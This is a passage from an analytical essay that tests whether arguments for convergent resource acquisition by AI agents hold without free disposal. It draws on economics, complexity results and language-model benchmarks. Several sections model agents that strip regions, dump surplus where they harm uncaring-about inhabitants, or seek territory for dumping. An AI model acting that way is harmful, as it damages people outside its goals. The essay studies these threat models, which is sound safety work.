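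Adding a margin for fees doesn't help, because there are no fees. The theorem holds again if we replace u with the most the agent can achieve outside region i when it may also dump items in region i, and if the combined plan can use up everything the lunch produces. But the theorem then shows little more than that the agent will take new items from the region if doing so beats every plan that takes none.

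A dump in a different region is more useful. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region j, which can hold any items and either return them unchanged or destroy them on request. Instead of leaving items unallocated, the agent can send them to j and have them destroyed before halting. If no plan needs j for anything else, this restores free disposal in the rest of the universe, and the original theorems apply there again.

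### Finding a plan with nothing left over

Banning leftovers can also make it much harder to work out whether any plan succeeds. Computer scientists study this problem using vector addition systems, in which each step changes a stock of several kinds of item by fixed amounts and no amount may fall below zero. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) describes two standard problems: coverability, where the aim is to reach at least a target stock, so leftovers are acceptable, and reachability, where the aim is to reach the target exactly. Solving coverability takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The difficulty of reachability grows far faster, like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows even a tower of exponentials as tall as the input is long.

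The copying argument works for coverability. Any sequence of steps that succeeds from one stock also succeeds from a larger one, because the extra items just remain at the end. The argument fails for reachability, because those extra items make the same sequence overshoot the target.

*The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (Czerwiński, Lasota and colleagues, 2018) writes these systems as short programs. A program for coverability ends with a plain "halt", and one for reachability may halt only if certain counters are zero. One example starts with C units in a counter and repeats a loop that removes one unit and adds two to another counter. With a plain "halt", the program could stop after any number of rounds up to C. If the first counter must be zero at the end, the program has to run exactly C rounds, and it finishes with 2C units in the second counter. A ban on leftovers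 can determine how much an agent produces, even if nobody wants the product.

These results don't carry over directly to the regional model, because its sets are all finite, while vector addition systems have no upper limit on stocks. But Hélouët, Markey and Raha (2019), in *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints*, find a similar contrast when storage has a cap. Their agent must reach a target without running out of energy. If energy above the cap is wasted, which corresponds to free disposal without free storage, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a lone agent can succeed. If the agent must never exceed the cap, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

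A soft cap falls between these two rules. The agent may exceed it a limited number of times or by a limited total amount. Hélouët and colleagues have in mind machines such as a plastic moulder, whose pressure tank can take too much liquid for a while, though this strains the valve. In one of their examples, the agent can't reach the target if its energy must never exceed 3, but it can if the level may exceed 3 three times and rise as high as 6. Limiting the total excess is rather like charging a fee on surplus and giving the agent a fixed budget to pay it. This version is PSPACE-complete too, so softening the ban doesn't make planning as easy as it is when the excess is discarded.

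### Regions as dumps

An agent with surplus to get rid of may do damage that Theorems 2 and 3 don't account for, because null actions can still change a region.

Suppose the gate agent starts with four units of fuel, needs two, and loses 0.1 for each unit it still has when it halts. If it leaves the other two unused, it scores 0.8. If it pours them into the desert, whose state doesn't affect its score, it scores 1. Under free disposal, leaving the desert untouched was one of its best options. With the penalty, every optimal strategy pollutes the desert unless the agent has somewhere else to put the fuel. Pouring away fuel yields no new items, so in the model the agent has taken only null actions in the desert.

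Costly disposal does not necessarily protect regions that an agent is indifferent to, because the effect depends on when the cost applies. A fee charged when resources arrive discourages the agent from taking surplus, and once the agent has paid, it gains nothing by dumping. A fee on leftover resources, or a rule against having them, gives the agent a reason to dump its surplus wherever it cares least about the consequences. If people live in that region and the agent doesn't care about them, the fee or rule makes them worse off.

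A cost on surplus can also make places to dump it worth acquiring. The earlier agent, with one unit too many and region a full of 1s, scored 3 when the universe had no other intact bits. A single intact bit in h is worth nothing in itself but raises the score to 4, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 1 to get access to that bit. In the worked case, two units of energy were also worth exactly 1.

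If the surplus consists of the items the agent needs to reach a distant region, the agent could use some of them to get there and dump the rest when it arrived.

An agent can dispose of any amount of surplus energy by flipping one worthless bit again and again. But if it dumps its surplus in a pit that fills up, it would keep needing new pits for as long as the surplus continued. Dropping free disposal can therefore remove one reason to gather resources and create a reason to gather territory. This happens only if the agent receives a surplus that it can't decline or use, and if keeping that surplus would be worse for it than dumping it.

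### When idle stock does damage

In the third case, the pool itself affects the regions. The transition function takes a further input, the set Iᵗ of items that the agent leaves idle at step t:

sᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Tᵢ(aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ, Iᵗ)

Suppose the gate agent has no energy, and the desert holds a four-unit battery that the agent can only take whole. Closing the gate uses two units and is worth 1. The agent also values an orchard at 2 if it is healthy and 0.5 if it is scorched, and any unit the agent holds idle for a step scorches the orchard. If the agent leaves the battery, it scores 2. If it takes the battery, closes the gate and leaves two units idle, it scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Theorem 2 fails because the agent does better without the battery, even though taking it would raise the combined value of the gate and orchard from 2 to 3 if the agent could ignore the spare units.

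If the agent can return the spare units to the desert on the same step as it closes the gate, no units are left idle and it scores 3. In that case, it takes the battery and returns half of the energy to the desert.

Theorem 3 can survive this change too, but it needs a larger margin. Suppose that under any plan, idle items can change the combined value of the regions other than i by at most D, and that they never make a plan infeasible. (They could do so by damaging a region that was due to return items the plan needs.) The condition is then

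U(b) > u + Δuᵢ + 2D

D appears twice because the damage can affect both sides of the comparison. The combined plan d may hold items that b alone wouldn't have, which can lower its value by up to D. The rival e may have dumped harmful items in region i, so it can be worth up to D more than the shortened plan that has to keep them. In the orchard example, the gain is 1 and D is 1.5, so the condition isn't met.

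An agent that doesn't care about the orchard loses nothing by leaving energy idle, and an agent that wants the orchard scorched gains by doing so. Anyone making a claim about agents with almost any goal would therefore have to consider how many of them care about the affected regions, and whether those agents want the damage or want to avoid it.

The original Bit Universe result is the most robust of the conclusions. Its proof does not add to the surplus, so it holds under (a) and (b), and also under (c) if the agent can always spend energy as it arrives.

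| Conclusion | (a) Fee when surplus arrives | (b) Agent must allocate everything and halt with an empty pool | (c) Idle items alter regions the agent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra resources never make the agent worse off | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Theorem 1 and Corollary 1: some optimal strategy takes new items from a region the agent is indifferent to | Can fail for any positive fee | Can fail | Can fail |
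| Theorems 2 and 3: every optimal strategy takes new items from the region | Hold if the gain also exceeds the fee paid | Can fail, because the region may serve as a dump | Hold if the gain exceeds Δuᵢ + 2D and no plan becomes infeasible |
| Bit Universe: with enough zeros elsewhere, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in h | Holds | Holds | Holds if the agent can spend each unit as it arrives |
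| An agent with no use for a region's resources can leave the region untouched at no loss | Holds | Can fail, because the agent may need to dump there | Can fail, because dumping there may prevent damage elsewhere |

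## What economists found when they dropped free disposal

Economists have removed free disposal from general equilibrium theory, which is much larger than the regional model and covers all the markets in an economy at once. A competitive equilibrium consists of a price for each good, a production plan for each firm and a bundle of goods for each consumer. At those prices, no firm could make more profit with another feasible plan, no consumer could afford a bundle they like better, and demand equals supply for every good.

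Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a Walrasian equilibrium exists under certain conditions, and Debreu's 1959 book *Theory of Value* gave a standard version of the theorem. Border's *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium* (2000) lists the conditions of a theorem based on Debreu's book, including the free-disposal axiom for producers, which lets a firm waste inputs and discard output.

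Free disposal rules out negative prices. Suppose rubbish has a price of −5, so that anyone who accepts a unit receives 5. A firm with free disposal can accept t units and discard them at no cost, which adds 5t to its profit. Since t has no upper limit, no plan maximises profit, so there is no equilibrium at this price. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Existence of Equilibria in Large Competitive Markets* that one firm with free disposal is enough to ensure that no equilibrium price is negative.

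According to Bergstrom's *Free Disposal* (2018), a good also can't have a negative price if some consumer who still wants other things finds it at least harmless. The entry opens with a scene from *Through the Looking-Glass* in which a sheep offers Alice one egg for fivepence farthing, or two for twopence on condition that she eats both. The second egg's price is therefore minus threepence farthing. Without that condition, Alice could buy two eggs, throw one away and keep the difference.

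### Where the original proof uses it

In Border's outline, the proof relies on free disposal at two points. Free disposal rules out negative equilibrium prices, so economists can scale the prices to add up to 1 and look for an equilibrium only among lists of nonnegative prices with that sum. These lists form a closed, bounded set without holes, which suits the theorems used to prove that an equilibrium exists.

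The search finds prices p at which no good is in short supply, though some goods may be left over. Let z be the list of excess demands (demand minus supply), so that no entry of z is positive. Consumers spend their whole income, so the total value p·z is zero. Since no price is negative, any good with leftovers must have a price of zero. If y is the firms' combined production plan, free disposal makes y + z feasible too, and it is just as profitable because p·z = 0. Under this new plan supply equals demand, but only because the firms dispose of the surplus.

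Anderson and colleagues object to assuming free disposal when the surplus is a pollutant. If burning one unit of coal produces one unit of electricity and one of carbon dioxide, the axiom implies that the same coal could produce the electricity without the carbon dioxide. In reality, the gas goes into the atmosphere and harms people whom the model treats as unaffected.

Border also gives an economy that satisfies every condition except free disposal and has no equilibrium. A firm can make any amount of two goods from nothing, and the only consumer always wants more of both. The firm has a most profitable plan only if neither price is above zero, but then the consumer's demand is unlimited. The lack of an equilibrium comes from production without inputs, not from surplus. Free disposal rules out such firms when combined with another of Debreu's conditions, that no plan can run in reverse.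 If a firm could make y from nothing, it could also discard 2y, leaving −y, the reverse of y. Border calls the example "cheap" because a more plausible assumption could rule it out directly.

### How they removed it

Lionel McKenzie proved results without free disposal in the 1950s. The best-known later proofs are in Hart and Kuhn's *A Proof of the Existence of Equilibrium without the Free Disposal Assumption* (1975) and Theodore Bergstrom's *How to Discard Free Disposability* (1976). Bergstrom's proof also drops the assumption of monotone preferences, which says that people always want more of every good, and adds no new assumptions.

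The main idea behind this line of work is to let prices be negative and to require that every market clear exactly. Yamazaki (2001), in *On a Problem of Proving the Existence of an Equilibrium*, gives an argument of this type. Imagine an auctioneer who sees the excess demands z and chooses prices p to make p·z as large as possible. If prices can't be negative, the most the auctioneer can do about a surplus is to set its price to zero, and the surplus may remain. With negative prices, any imbalance at all allows p·z to be positive. For example, suppose two units of rubbish are left over and bread is one unit short, so z = (−2, 1). Prices of −2/3 for rubbish and 1/3 for bread give

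p·z = 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3

But consumers can't spend more than their incomes, so p·z is never above zero when z is what people demand at prices p. So if the auctioneer's prices lead people to demand exactly the z the auctioneer saw, z must be zero, and there are no leftovers to discard.

It remains to show that such a match exists. The possible prices are now all the lists whose absolute values add up to 1, and these form a surface around a hole, where all prices would be zero. The usual theorems don't apply to a set with a hole. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2021), in *Walrasian equilibrium theory with and without free-disposal*, mention a solution that uses a modified budget, due to Bergstrom and Wayne Shafer. In its usual form, it works as follows:

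1. Fill the hole by allowing lists whose absolute values add up to any number s between 0 and 1.
2. Give consumers a bonus income of 1 − s between them.
3. Suppose z is not zero. The auctioneer then chooses prices with s = 1 and p·z > 0. But the bonus is zero when s = 1, so consumers can't afford this. Therefore z is zero.
4. If consumers always spend everything they have, p·z equals the bonus. Since z is zero, the bonus is zero too, and s = 1.

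The bonus is zero by the end, so the result is an ordinary equilibrium with at least one nonzero price. The argument needs continuity and convexity conditions, as the original proof did, but not free disposal.

Negative prices are possible only if buyers can't discard things either. Anderson and colleagues point out that the classical model tacitly lets consumers buy something and leave it unused, like old food in the refrigerator. If rubbish had a negative price, such consumers would accept unlimited amounts of it and spend the money on other goods. Anderson and colleagues therefore require anyone who accepts a harmful good to absorb or eliminate it. Similarly, the agent in the regional model could escape a ban on leftovers if it had a single region where it could dump things harmlessly.

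### Negative electricity prices

Wholesale electricity often has a negative price because a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, and batteries can absorb only some of the surplus. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counted 457 hours of negative prices in 2024, about 5% of the year, up from 301 in 2023 (pv magazine, *Germany records 457 hours of negative electricity prices in 2024*, 2025). The analytics firm Montel counted 397 such hours in Spain in the first quarter of 2026, up from 48 in the same quarter of 2025 (Gilliver, Euronews, 2026).

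Electricity can be hard to throw away, even though an operator can switch off a solar farm. A farm that receives a subsidy for each unit it generates loses money by switching off, and some power stations are slow and expensive to restart. The owners of such plants would rather pay someone to take the electricity than shut down.

The price also measures the disposal cost. At a price of −€20 per megawatt-hour, anyone who can get rid of a megawatt-hour for less than €20 profits by doing so. In a competitive market, a price that low means the cheaper methods are already in use or nobody can expand them in time. If someone could dispose of any amount for free, the price would never fall below zero.

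### Infinitely many agents

With finitely many agents, standard conditions guarantee both a free-disposal equilibrium, in which some goods may be left over and vanish, and an equilibrium in which markets clear exactly and prices may be negative. The 2021 paper by Anderson and colleagues, published in *Economic Theory* in 2022, shows that with infinitely many agents, similar conditions still guarantee a free-disposal equilibrium but not one in which markets clear exactly.

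In one of its examples, the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent t starts with 1/2ᵗ units of a good and the same amount of a bad, so there are two units of each in total. Nobody can consume more than three units of either. A unit of the good raises everyone's utility by 1, while a unit of the bad lowers agent 0's utility by 1 and every later agent t's by only 1/t.

Suppose first that the list stops at agent 10. If the good has a price of 1 and the bad has a price of −0.1, agent 10 loses 0.1 by taking a unit of the bad and receives 0.1 for it, so it is willing to take the whole supply. Everyone else minds the bad more and would rather pay to avoid it, so the markets clear. If the list stops at agent 1,000 instead, the markets clear in the same way when the bad has a price of −0.001.

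If the list of agents is infinite, no price clears the market. At a price of −0.001, every agent after number 1,000 wants three units of the bad, but only two units exist. The same problem arises at every other negative price from some point in the list onward. At a price of zero or above, nobody takes the bad and two units are left over. Free disposal would solve this by allowing a price of zero with both units thrown away.

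The 2025 paper discusses a related example by Chiaki Hara, in which the most tolerant consumers take on far more than their share. In a version with 1,000 consumers who each start with one unit of the bad, the most tolerant consumer ends up with about 134 units, and the most tolerant 1% end up with 39% of the total. As the number of consumers grows, the fraction who take on almost all of the bad shrinks toward zero. Anderson and colleagues regard this as physically impossible. Someone with land might agree to store other people's garbage, for example, but only as much as the land will hold. They prove that, with suitable limits on what each consumer can absorb, an equilibrium without free disposal exists even in a very large economy with production and pollution. Yamazaki instead restores existence by assuming that almost everyone agrees on which goods they would want without limit.

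So exact market clearing can survive in large economies, but it needs assumptions about where the surplus can go, which free disposal makes unnecessary.

### The shadow price for a single planner

Each of a planner's resources has a shadow price, even if the planner never trades and so has no market prices. The shadow price is the change in the best value the planner can achieve when it has one more unit of the resource. For a continuously divisible resource, it is the slope of that best value as a function of the stock r.

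Let g(x) be the amount of the resource that plan x uses, and let r be the stock. If the rule is "use at most r", the planner can choose any plan with g(x) ≤ r. A larger stock rules out none of these plans, so by the copying argument the shadow price can't be negative. But if the rule is "use exactly r", the planner must choose a plan with g(x) = r. A larger stock then replaces all the old options with new ones, which may be worse.

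For example, let x be the amount used and let its value be −(x − 2)², so that two units would be ideal. With r = 3, a planner who may use less than the full stock uses two units and scores 0. A planner who must use all three scores −(3 − 2)² = −1. In general, the second planner's best value is −(r − 2)², which has the slope

−2(r − 2)

At r = 3 the shadow price is −2. (One whole extra unit lowers the value by 3, from −1 to −4, because the slope gets steeper along the way.)

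| Stock r | Best value, use at most r | Shadow price | Best value, use exactly r | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The two rules agree until the planner has enough. Beyond that point, the surplus has a shadow price of zero under the first rule, just as leftover goods have a price of zero in Debreu's theorem, and a negative shadow price under the second.

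The same calculation covers disposal costs in between. Suppose the planner with three units can discard any amount at a cost of c per unit, so that using x units scores

−(x − 2)² − c(3 − x)

If c is 0.5, the best choice is to use 2.25 units and discard the other 0.75, which scores −0.4375. The shadow price is −0.5, because the planner would discard any further unit and lower the score by 0.5 per unit. If c is 2 or more, discarding isn't worthwhile and the shadow price stays at −2. More generally, if the planner can always discard a unit for c, an extra unit can never lower the best value by more than c. The shadow price therefore can't fall below −c, just as the cost of disposal limits how far the price of electricity can fall.

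### How close the parallel is

The guarantee that prices are never negative corresponds closely to the claim that extra resources never hurt. A consumer who starts with the bundle e can afford any bundle x with p·x ≤ p·e. One more unit of some good raises the right-hand side by that good's price. If the price is zero or positive, the consumer can still afford everything they could before, so option inclusion holds. If it is negative, the consumer has become poorer and may have to give something up. (This assumes that the consumer is too small to affect prices; a large trader can sometimes gain by destroying part of what it owns.)

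Economists gave up this guarantee and kept the existence of equilibrium. This suited their purposes, because a theory of markets mainly requires that some set of prices will balance supply and demand. In the regional model, the corresponding result is only that the agent has a best strategy, which doesn't establish whether it will gather resources. A best strategy may not even exist when the agent has to use everything, as happened with the gate agent that had two tokens it couldn't get rid of. The economic models avoid that failure by assuming that each consumer could, if necessary, consume everything they start with.

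The success of Hart, Kuhn and Bergstrom is therefore poor evidence that arguments for convergent resource acquisition could do without free disposal, because those arguments depend on what economists lost when they dropped the assumption.

Without the guarantee, some prices can still be zero or positive. Anderson and colleagues contrast carbon dioxide with atmospheric oxygen, which is so plentiful that its price is zero and which does no harm to anyone who leaves it unused. They also argue that free disposal is the right assumption when throwing something away affects nobody else. Their proof counts an outcome as possible even if it leaves goods over, so it assumes that the owner can get rid of them at no cost and doesn't cover an agent whose surplus is a burden to itself.

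Economists need to know what people want to solve for the equilibrium and find which goods have negative prices. They also need to know this to find a shadow price. If the planner's ideal amount is a instead of 2, the shadow price of a stock of three units under the "exactly r" rule is 2(a − 3), which is −2 for a planner who wants two units and 4 for one who wants five. If all we know is that a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, a very small addition to the stock would be welcome with probability 70%. Extra resources are then useful more often than not, but this depends on the assumed range of goals. With a range of 0 to 4, the probability would be 25%.

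An agent can also get rid of unwanted goods more easily in a market than alone. Under Bergstrom's condition, one willing taker is enough to keep a good's price from being negative, even if everyone else dislikes the good. Someone with unwanted coal, for example, can usually find a buyer. The agent in the regional model has nobody to sell to, so whether its surplus is harmless depends on what the agent can do with it on its own.

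## Whether a single agent can ignore surplus at no cost

An agent with nobody to trade with can keep its surplus, discard it, or leave it uncollected. In the regional model, none of these makes the agent worse off. Outside the model, stored goods need upkeep, more options take longer to consider, and spare resources can tempt an agent to do something it would now rather not do.

### Holding matter and energy

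Unused fuel needs a tank, idle machines rust, and stacked timber has to be watched for fire even if no one would steal it. An agent that collects surplus energy it can't store also has to shed it as heat.

A rough estimate shows the size of this cost. The 10⁷ joules of sunlight that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give for a square metre of land each day, a figure from Freitas, average out at 116 watts. Suppose an agent in space collects this much energy and has no use for it. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this comes to

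5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 459 watts

The agent therefore needs about a quarter of a square metre of radiator facing empty space. On Earth, the surroundings radiate heat back. If they are at 290 kelvin, each square metre loses a net total of about 58 watts, and the agent needs two square metres, or less if air or water carries away some of the heat.

The radiator needed to shed surplus energy as heat is a modest cost. An agent that used the energy would also have to shed nearly all of it as heat, but would gain something from it. An agent with no use for the energy gets nothing in return for the radiator, so even a small cost is a reason not to collect the energy.

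An agent can avoid this cost by leaving the resource where it is. Sunlight that nobody collects warms the ground, and the ground radiates the heat away without any equipment. But that sunlight is lost for good, so an agent that expects to need energy later may have to collect and store it now. Plant matter holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight by the same figures, but most of that energy remains stored if the agent does nothing. An agent that might need it next year can leave the forest standing until then.

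Suppose storing a unit costs h per time step and the agent will need it in T steps, so storing it until then costs hT. The agent does better to leave the unit in place until the agent needs it if hT is more than the agent would lose by waiting, for example from timber burning in a forest fire or from slower delivery.

In the Bit Universe, an agent does equally well by burning a bit now or leaving it intact, because energy keeps as well in the bit as in the pool. If the pool required any upkeep, the agent would burn each bit only when it was ready to spend the energy. Upkeep would therefore delay the stripping of a region, but would prevent it only if the agent never found a use for what is there.

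Better engineering reduces this upkeep. A radiator at 600 kelvin sheds sixteen times as much heat per square metre as one at 300, so the agent in space could use a radiator with a sixteenth of the area. It would still need a radiator, though, and a more capable agent may also have more surplus to hold. Measuring the total energy, materials and working time that an agent uses on its idle stock each year would show whether greater capability eliminates the upkeep.

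### Considering more options

Gallow objects that more options take more deliberation, and adds that it isn't irrational to want to choose from a curated list. Time alone can be a reason not to pursue more resources. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources or improve its own thinking would delay the delivery.

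A simple model shows when a smaller menu is better. Suppose the value of each option is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns an option's value only by considering it, at a cost of c. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that considers all of them can expect

n/(n + 1) − cn

Adding one more option to a menu of n raises the first term by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The extra option makes the agent worse off if this increase is less than c. With c = 0.01, the ideal menu has nine options.

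| Options on the menu | Average value of the best | Cost of considering them all | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

A menu of 49 options is no better than a single option, and a menu of 99 is worth nothing. If a more capable agent can consider each option with a hundredth of the effort, its ideal menu grows to 99 options, but a menu of 9,999 would still be worth nothing to it. Greater capability therefore removes the problem only if the effort per option falls faster than the menu grows.

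But the agent doesn't have to consider every option. It could follow a rule such as "stop at the first option that is good enough". If the best option so far is worth x, examining one more will improve on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. With c = 0.01, examining another is worthwhile only while x is below about 0.86. An agent with an unlimited menu that stops at that point considers about seven options on average and nets 0.86, which is better than the 0.81 it got from its ideal menu of nine. Under this rule an extra option of the same kind never hurts, because the agent can leave it unexamined, which is the copying argument applied to thinking instead of fuel.

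However, setting the rule's threshold takes deliberation, because the agent has to work out how much the options vary and how much effort it takes to examine each one. This deliberation may be trivial for an agent that does it once and reuses the answer, but an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar kinds of option has to repeat it.

Keeping to the rule can also be costly if the extra options are worse than the old ones and the agent can't tell them apart. Suppose 990 worthless options are mixed in with the original nine. An agent that looks at random needs 100 looks on average to find one of the originals. At 0.01 a look, the search costs as much as the best possible option is worth. The agent can avoid this by keeping a list of the nine and going straight to them, but it must then store the list, keep it up to date and notice when an option outside it would be better. Ignoring options costs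 nothing only if the old ones remain as easy to find as before.

None of this arises in the regional model, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge in their list of future work. They write that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their model isn't suited to finding the conditions under which a bounded agent (one with limited reasoning power) would start stripping regions. They are still confident that a powerful enough approximate maximiser would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how.

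They also suggest that bounded agents may have convergent goals of their own, such as acquiring computing power or learning facts that are hard to compute. The effort of deliberating makes some surplus options harmful, but it can therefore also give the agent a reason to acquire whatever would make deliberation easier.

### AI systems with extra tools and extra reasoning

Experiments on language models measure something close to these costs. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems simulated office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. The six necessary tools were always available, and the researchers varied the total from 8 to 128 by adding tools that were useless for the task. The instructions explained how to recognise the right tools, so each system had a rule for ignoring the surplus.

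Across 21 combinations of model and settings, the larger menu of tools lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points when the extra tools disappeared after the first correct call, and by 17.5 points when they stayed. Most of the loss came from a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on each response, which many systems reached before calling any tool. Raising the limit sixteenfold reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7 for the six combinations that had reached it most often.

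In the version where the extra tools disappeared, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded as often with 128 tools as with 8, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell by 52 points. But someone still has to pay for the input tokens. When the full menu stayed visible, the average input per task rose from about 15,700 tokens to 37,700.

Filtering the tools beforehand saves that reading but introduces mistakes. Xu and colleagues also had separate programs pick 16 tools from a catalogue of 2,048. A simple word-matching program included all the needed tools only 19% of the time, while one that first chose the relevant application did so 78% of the time. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), another filter found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 but only 44% in one of 2,000. A rule for ignoring options can therefore take little computation and still harm the agent's performance, because it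 sometimes discards an option the agent needed.

Extra reasoning time can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statistics inserted in between. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When models chose their own reasoning length and there were five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Length may not have caused those errors, because a model that is already confused may reason for longer. The result for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence, because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

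Newer models mostly benefit from more reasoning, though not on every task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but on a set of command-line tasks, every model failed some at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Repeated runs suggested that these reversals were about as common as chance would produce. Effort had a clearer effect on price. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

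*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) found that raising the effort setting of a Claude Opus model from its default to the maximum increased its success rate at identifying a missing scientific mechanism from 35% to 93%. But in 33 of the 198 runs at maximum effort, the model's reasoning used up the token budget before it submitted its results.

So far, more capable models lose much less accuracy when given surplus options, but they still use extra tokens and time. One could test whether this holds for later models by giving each the same task and total budget, adding options it doesn't need, and recording its success rate and its use of tokens and time. If a model could ignore surplus without any loss, the added options would change neither.

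### Choices that a later self will make

An agent may also prefer fewer options because of what it will want later. Economists study this with models in which the agent picks a menu now and an item from that menu later. Two well-known theories differ on whether a larger menu can be worse.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps considers someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. Suppose a diner must decide today whether tomorrow's menu will offer soup, cake or both. Tomorrow, the diner is equally likely to value soup at 10 and cake at 4, or soup at 3 and cake at 8. The soup-only menu is worth 6.5 on average, and the cake-only menu 6. The menu with both is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9, because the diner can choose after learning which they prefer.

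In general, Kreps's theory gives a menu A the value

V(A) = the sum over s of [the largest U(x, s) for any x in A]

where s stands for a possible future taste and U(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, weighted by how much that taste counts. Adding an item to A can't lower any of the maximums, so a larger menu is never worse. But Kreps assumes this at the start, as an axiom about the preferences that the theory covers. The theorem shows how to represent people who like flexibility and does not show that everyone does.

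Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer drop that axiom in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They replace it with a different one: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Kreps's diner breaks this rule, because having both dishes was worth more than having either alone. In their theory each item has an ordinary value u and a temptation value v, and a menu is worth

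W(A) = the largest [u(x) + v(x)] for any x in A − the largest v(y) for any y in A

Suppose the diner now has settled tastes, with u = 10 for soup and 4 for cake. Soup isn't tempting, so its v is 0, while cake has a v of 3. The soup-only menu is worth 10 and the cake-only menu is worth 4. With both available, the diner chooses soup, because the first term is the larger of 10 + 0 and 4 + 3. But the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7, because resisting the cake reduces its value by 3. If cake had a v of 8 instead, the diner would choose cake, and the menu with both would be worth no more than cake alone.

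With the milder temptation, the diner eats the same soup from either menu but is still worse off with the menu that includes cake, because choosing the soup now means resisting the cake. An observer who saw only what the diner ate would conclude that the cake had made no difference.

When a surplus is tempting, discarding it and ignoring it can lead to different payoffs, although free disposal treats them as equivalent. A diner who can throw the cake away beforehand without losing anything gets the full 10, while one who keeps it and tries to ignore it gets 7. An agent in this position has free disposal in the full sense only if it can discard the surplus before the temptation begins, in a way it can't easily reverse.

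An agent whose preferences change can face the same problem even if it has no trouble with self-control. Suppose a diner values soup at 10 and cake at 4 today, but knows she will prefer cake when she orders tomorrow. By today's values, a menu with both is worth 4, because she will choose the cake, and a menu with only soup is worth 10. Tastes also change in Kreps's theory, but the agent accepts its future tastes and wants to satisfy them. Whether the extra option helps or harms therefore depends on whether the agent accepts its later preferences.

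The agent in the regional model can't have this problem, because it chooses its whole strategy at the start and its utility function never changes. A real agent might try to get the same result by protecting its current desires, so that its later self wants what it wants now. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality gives an agent with randomly chosen desires some bias towards keeping them. But an agent with stable desires can still be tempted, since Gul and Pesendorfer's diner knows all along what both dishes are worth and how tempting they are.

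Greater capability doesn't clearly remove the cost of ignoring surplus. A capable agent may be better at restricting its own access to the surplus, but its later self will be just as good at undoing the restriction or acquiring more. Capability helps if it includes the ability to remove the temptation or to make commitments that the later self can't undo.

One could measure the cost by offering an agent a choice of menus in advance and finding out how much it would pay for the smaller one. The diner with the milder temptation would pay up to 3 to have the cake removed. An agent might also pay to avoid deliberation, so a second test would add a dish that takes just as long to consider but tempts no one. If the agent pays to remove the cake but not the untempting dish, temptation or a change of preferences is the more likely explanation. The agent's choice when both soup and cake are available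 helps to distinguish these two explanations, because an agent that still picks the soup was paying to avoid the effort of resisting the cake.

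## Whether other agents' reactions make extra resources harmful

An agent with rivals can be worse off with a surplus even if storing it uses no resources and the agent is never tempted to use it. The copying argument, that a richer agent can carry out any plan a poorer one could, compares two agents in the same environment. But when others can see what an agent holds, they may treat a rich agent differently from a poor one, so the same plan can have a different result.

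### A stockpile that provokes an attack

Suppose the gate agent has the two units of energy it needs to close its gate, and the closed gate is worth 10 to it. A neighbour owns a well that it values at 8. Before the agent can close the gate, the neighbour sees how much energy the agent has and decides whether to attack. An attack lowers the neighbour's payoff by 3. It also destroys all the agent's energy and jams the gate half-open, which is worth 4 to the agent.

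Two units aren't enough to seize the well, so the neighbour leaves the agent alone. Now suppose the agent receives four more. It has no interest in the well and would leave the extra units idle, but the neighbour doesn't know this and thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent with six units will seize the well. If the neighbour waits, it now loses 4 on average, more than it would lose by attacking.

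| Agent's stock | Neighbour's expected loss from waiting | Neighbour's loss from attacking | Neighbour's choice | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0 | 3 | Wait | 10 |
| 6 units | 4 | 3 | Attack | 4 |

With six units, the agent can still choose every action it could choose with two, but it loses 6 because of units it did not intend to use.

The neighbour attacks because it doesn't know the agent's goals. Arguments for convergent resource acquisition also assume that the agent's goals are unknown, and a neighbour convinced by them would probably put its chance of losing the well above 50%.

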